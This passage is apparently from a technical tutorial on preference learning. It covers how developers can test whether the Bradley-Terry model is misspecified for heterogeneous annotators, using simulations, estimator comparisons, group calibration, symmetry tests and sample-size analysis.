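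Higher held-out accuracy for the sign estimator would still suggest that the Bradley-Terry model is misspecified for real annotators, provided the gain was clear and repeated and both methods were properly trained. If one logistic curve described everybody and labels were plentiful, the Bradley-Terry estimator would pick the majority's winner on nearly every pair, so the sign estimator could gain almost nothing. The gain would not show that the sign estimator's answer is also closer to mean utility, because that depends on symmetry, which cannot be tested by measuring accuracy.

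### Simulating a population with a known mean

The 29% reduction may not hold for other developers, whose features, annotators and prompts will differ. To repeat the experiment for their own setting, they need the feature vectors for their own pairs, a utility vector for each simulated annotator, and the same number of annotators and labels per annotator as in their real dataset.

The tests should begin with a run in which every annotator has the mean utility vector. Both estimators should approach that vector as the number of labels grows. If the Bradley-Terry estimate is far off but keeps improving, the dataset is too small for that many features. If it stops improving while still far off, the problem is in the training, and the same problem would distort any later comparison with heterogeneous annotators.

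It is worth testing the code on two features before 2,880, because the right answers are known. With independent normal features of variance 1 and unlimited labels, the angular errors in three populations from earlier sections are:

| Annotators' utility vectors | Bradley-Terry | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone $(1,0)$ | 0° | 0° |
| Half $(2,-1)$, half $(0,1)$ | 13° | 0° |
| 90% $(1,0.5)$, 10% $(1,-9.5)$ | 42° | 44° |

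With 100,000 labels, the Bradley-Terry error should be within about a degree of these values. The sign estimator is noisier and may be a few degrees off. If it is off by 10 degrees or more in the middle population, the steepness $\lambda$ probably never rose far enough. An error near zero in the last population would suggest a bug, since neither estimator can recover that mean.

### Comparing the two fits

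On real labels, a developer can fit both estimators and measure how far apart the estimates are. If the Bradley-Terry model is right, both should converge to the same direction, so a large gap suggests that the model is wrong. The Hausman test in econometrics uses the same logic to compare an efficient estimator with one that needs weaker assumptions.

The share of held-out pairs on which the two fits pick different winners is a better measure of the gap than the raw angle, because directions in which responses hardly vary inflate the angle. To see how much of the gap chance alone could produce, the developer can split the annotators into two halves and fit each estimator to each half. A 7% disagreement between the sign fit and the Bradley-Terry fit means little if the two sign fits disagree with each other on 6% of pairs, but it is hard to attribute to chance if they disagree on only 1%.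 The simulation with identical annotators gives another benchmark, and would also reveal a gap that comes from training the two estimators differently.

When the gap is real, the developer can read the pairs that produce it to see which preference the Bradley-Terry fit has distorted. In the population split between $(2,-1)$ and $(0,1)$, for example, nearly all of the fit's mistakes favour the warmer response.

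A small gap between the two estimators does not show that either is accurate. In the population where 10% of annotators find irreverent humour deeply offensive, the estimators are only about 2 degrees apart, but both are badly wrong.

### Calibration by group

Calibration over the whole dataset can look fine when no group's choices match the predictions. In the population split between $(2,-1)$ and $(0,1)$, the Bradley-Terry estimate was $(0.62, 0.14)$, which gives these predictions:

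| Pair differs by | Predicted share | Everyone | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of detail | 65% | 69% | 88% | 50% |
| One unit of warmth | 53% | 50% | 27% | 73% |

The predictions are off by about 4 percentage points overall, but by up to 27 points for individual groups. A developer who plotted only the pooled shares might attribute the small errors to chance.

Miscalibration by group shows that annotators differ, but the direction of the pooled estimate is wrong only if annotators' decisiveness is related to their tastes. To check this, the developer can fit a Bradley-Terry model to each group and compare the spread of the predicted score differences. Here the spread is 2.2 for the first group and 1 for the second, so the pooled fit gives the first group too little weight.

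The check works only if annotators who disagree tend to fall into different groups. People of the same age or nationality may differ among themselves as much as the whole population does. Zhang and colleagues found that response style was among the main causes of disagreement, so grouping annotators by how often they choose the longer response might reveal more than grouping them by demographics. Prompts should be grouped too, since miscalibration that appears only on vague prompts is due more to the prompts than to the annotators.

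This check doesn't work for the sign estimator, because its scores don't predict shares. A developer can still compare how often each group's choices match the estimator's predicted winners, and look for a group that matches much less often than the others, such as 45% of the time when the others match 75%.

### Testing symmetry

A developer who has only anonymous labels can look for majorities that flip as a feature difference shrinks, but must know who gave each label to test symmetry directly.

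When annotators have hundreds of labels each, the developer can estimate each annotator's weight on a few important features, such as length, warmth or irreverence. If the population is symmetric, the mean and median of each feature's weights should be about equal. In the irreverence example they differ even in sign, with a median of 0.5 and a mean of −0.5.

A logistic fit to a few dozen labels is biased, especially for decisive people, so the estimates can look asymmetric even when the population is symmetric. The developer should therefore simulate a symmetric population with the same number of labels per annotator, apply the same estimators to it, and measure the typical gap between the mean and median. A gap in the real data well above the simulated gaps is evidence of asymmetry.

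A group with strong objections is easy to find if its members are in the sample. When two otherwise equal responses differ by a full unit of irreverence, an annotator from the majority that favours irreverence rejects the more irreverent one 38% of the time. The chance of them doing this ten times out of ten is about 1 in 17,000, so anyone who does almost certainly belongs to the minority. Measuring how strongly the minority objects requires pairs that differ less in irreverence. The strength of their objection determines whether mean utility favours irreverence, because the mean turns negative once the minority's weight falls below −4.5. At a full unit, a minority annotator with a weight of −4.5 picks the irreverent response 1% of the time and one with a weight of −9.5 almost never does, so the two are hard to tell apart. At a fifth of a unit, the rates are 29% and 13%, and about 30 labels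 from the minority would distinguish them.

However, the group has to be in the sample. A random team of 20 annotators has a 12% chance of including nobody from a 10% minority, and a team of 40 has a 1.5% chance. For harmful or offensive content, recruiting from the groups most likely to object is safer than relying on random sampling to include them.

If the test fails and the developer knows which annotator gave each label, they can model annotators separately or apply the two-label correction from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. For anonymous labels, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, suggest recording how long each choice took. They use a drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches the threshold for one option, so stronger preferences produce faster answers.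 Response times can therefore distinguish two people who both always reject a response but do so at different speeds. Echenique and colleagues prove that their estimator converges to the true average preference even if every annotator makes only one choice. However, it requires response times to reflect strength of preference, and when the answers are long, annotators may spend much more time reading them than deciding between them.

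### Repeating at several sample sizes

A single sample size can't separate bias from sampling error, but two can. If the squared error is the squared bias plus a term that shrinks like $1/n$, and the simulated error is $E_1$ at some sample size and $E_2$ at four times that size, then

$$\text{bias}^2 \approx \frac{4E_2^2 - E_1^2}{3}$$

If quadrupling the number of labels reduces the error from 20 to 16 degrees, the bias is about 14 degrees, so most of the remaining error would persist however many labels were added. The exact sign estimator's error shrinks more slowly, so the same formula applies when the number of labels increases eightfold instead of fourfold.

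Echenique and colleagues report this kind of failure in their experiments on synthetic and real-world datasets, where the standard baselines stopped improving at a "bias floor". The training procedure is responsible for such a floor if it also appears in the run with identical annotators, while heterogeneity is responsible if it appears only when annotators differ.

A developer with real labels can't compute the error but can track the gap between the two estimators as labels are added. The gap keeps shrinking if sampling error causes it and levels off if misspecification does. In the population with vectors $(2,-1)$ and $(0,1)$, it would level off at 13 degrees.

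Developers need to check separately whether they have enough annotators. More labels from the same 40 people bring the estimate closer to the mean of those 40, which may not be close to the population mean. Suppose weights on warmth have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5 across the population. The average weight among 40 random annotators then has a standard error of 0.8, nearly as large as the mean, however many pairs each of them labels. With 4,000 annotators, the standard error would be 0.08. If the estimate varies much more when a developer resamples whole annotators than when they resample individual labels, they should spend the next part of the budget on new annotators.
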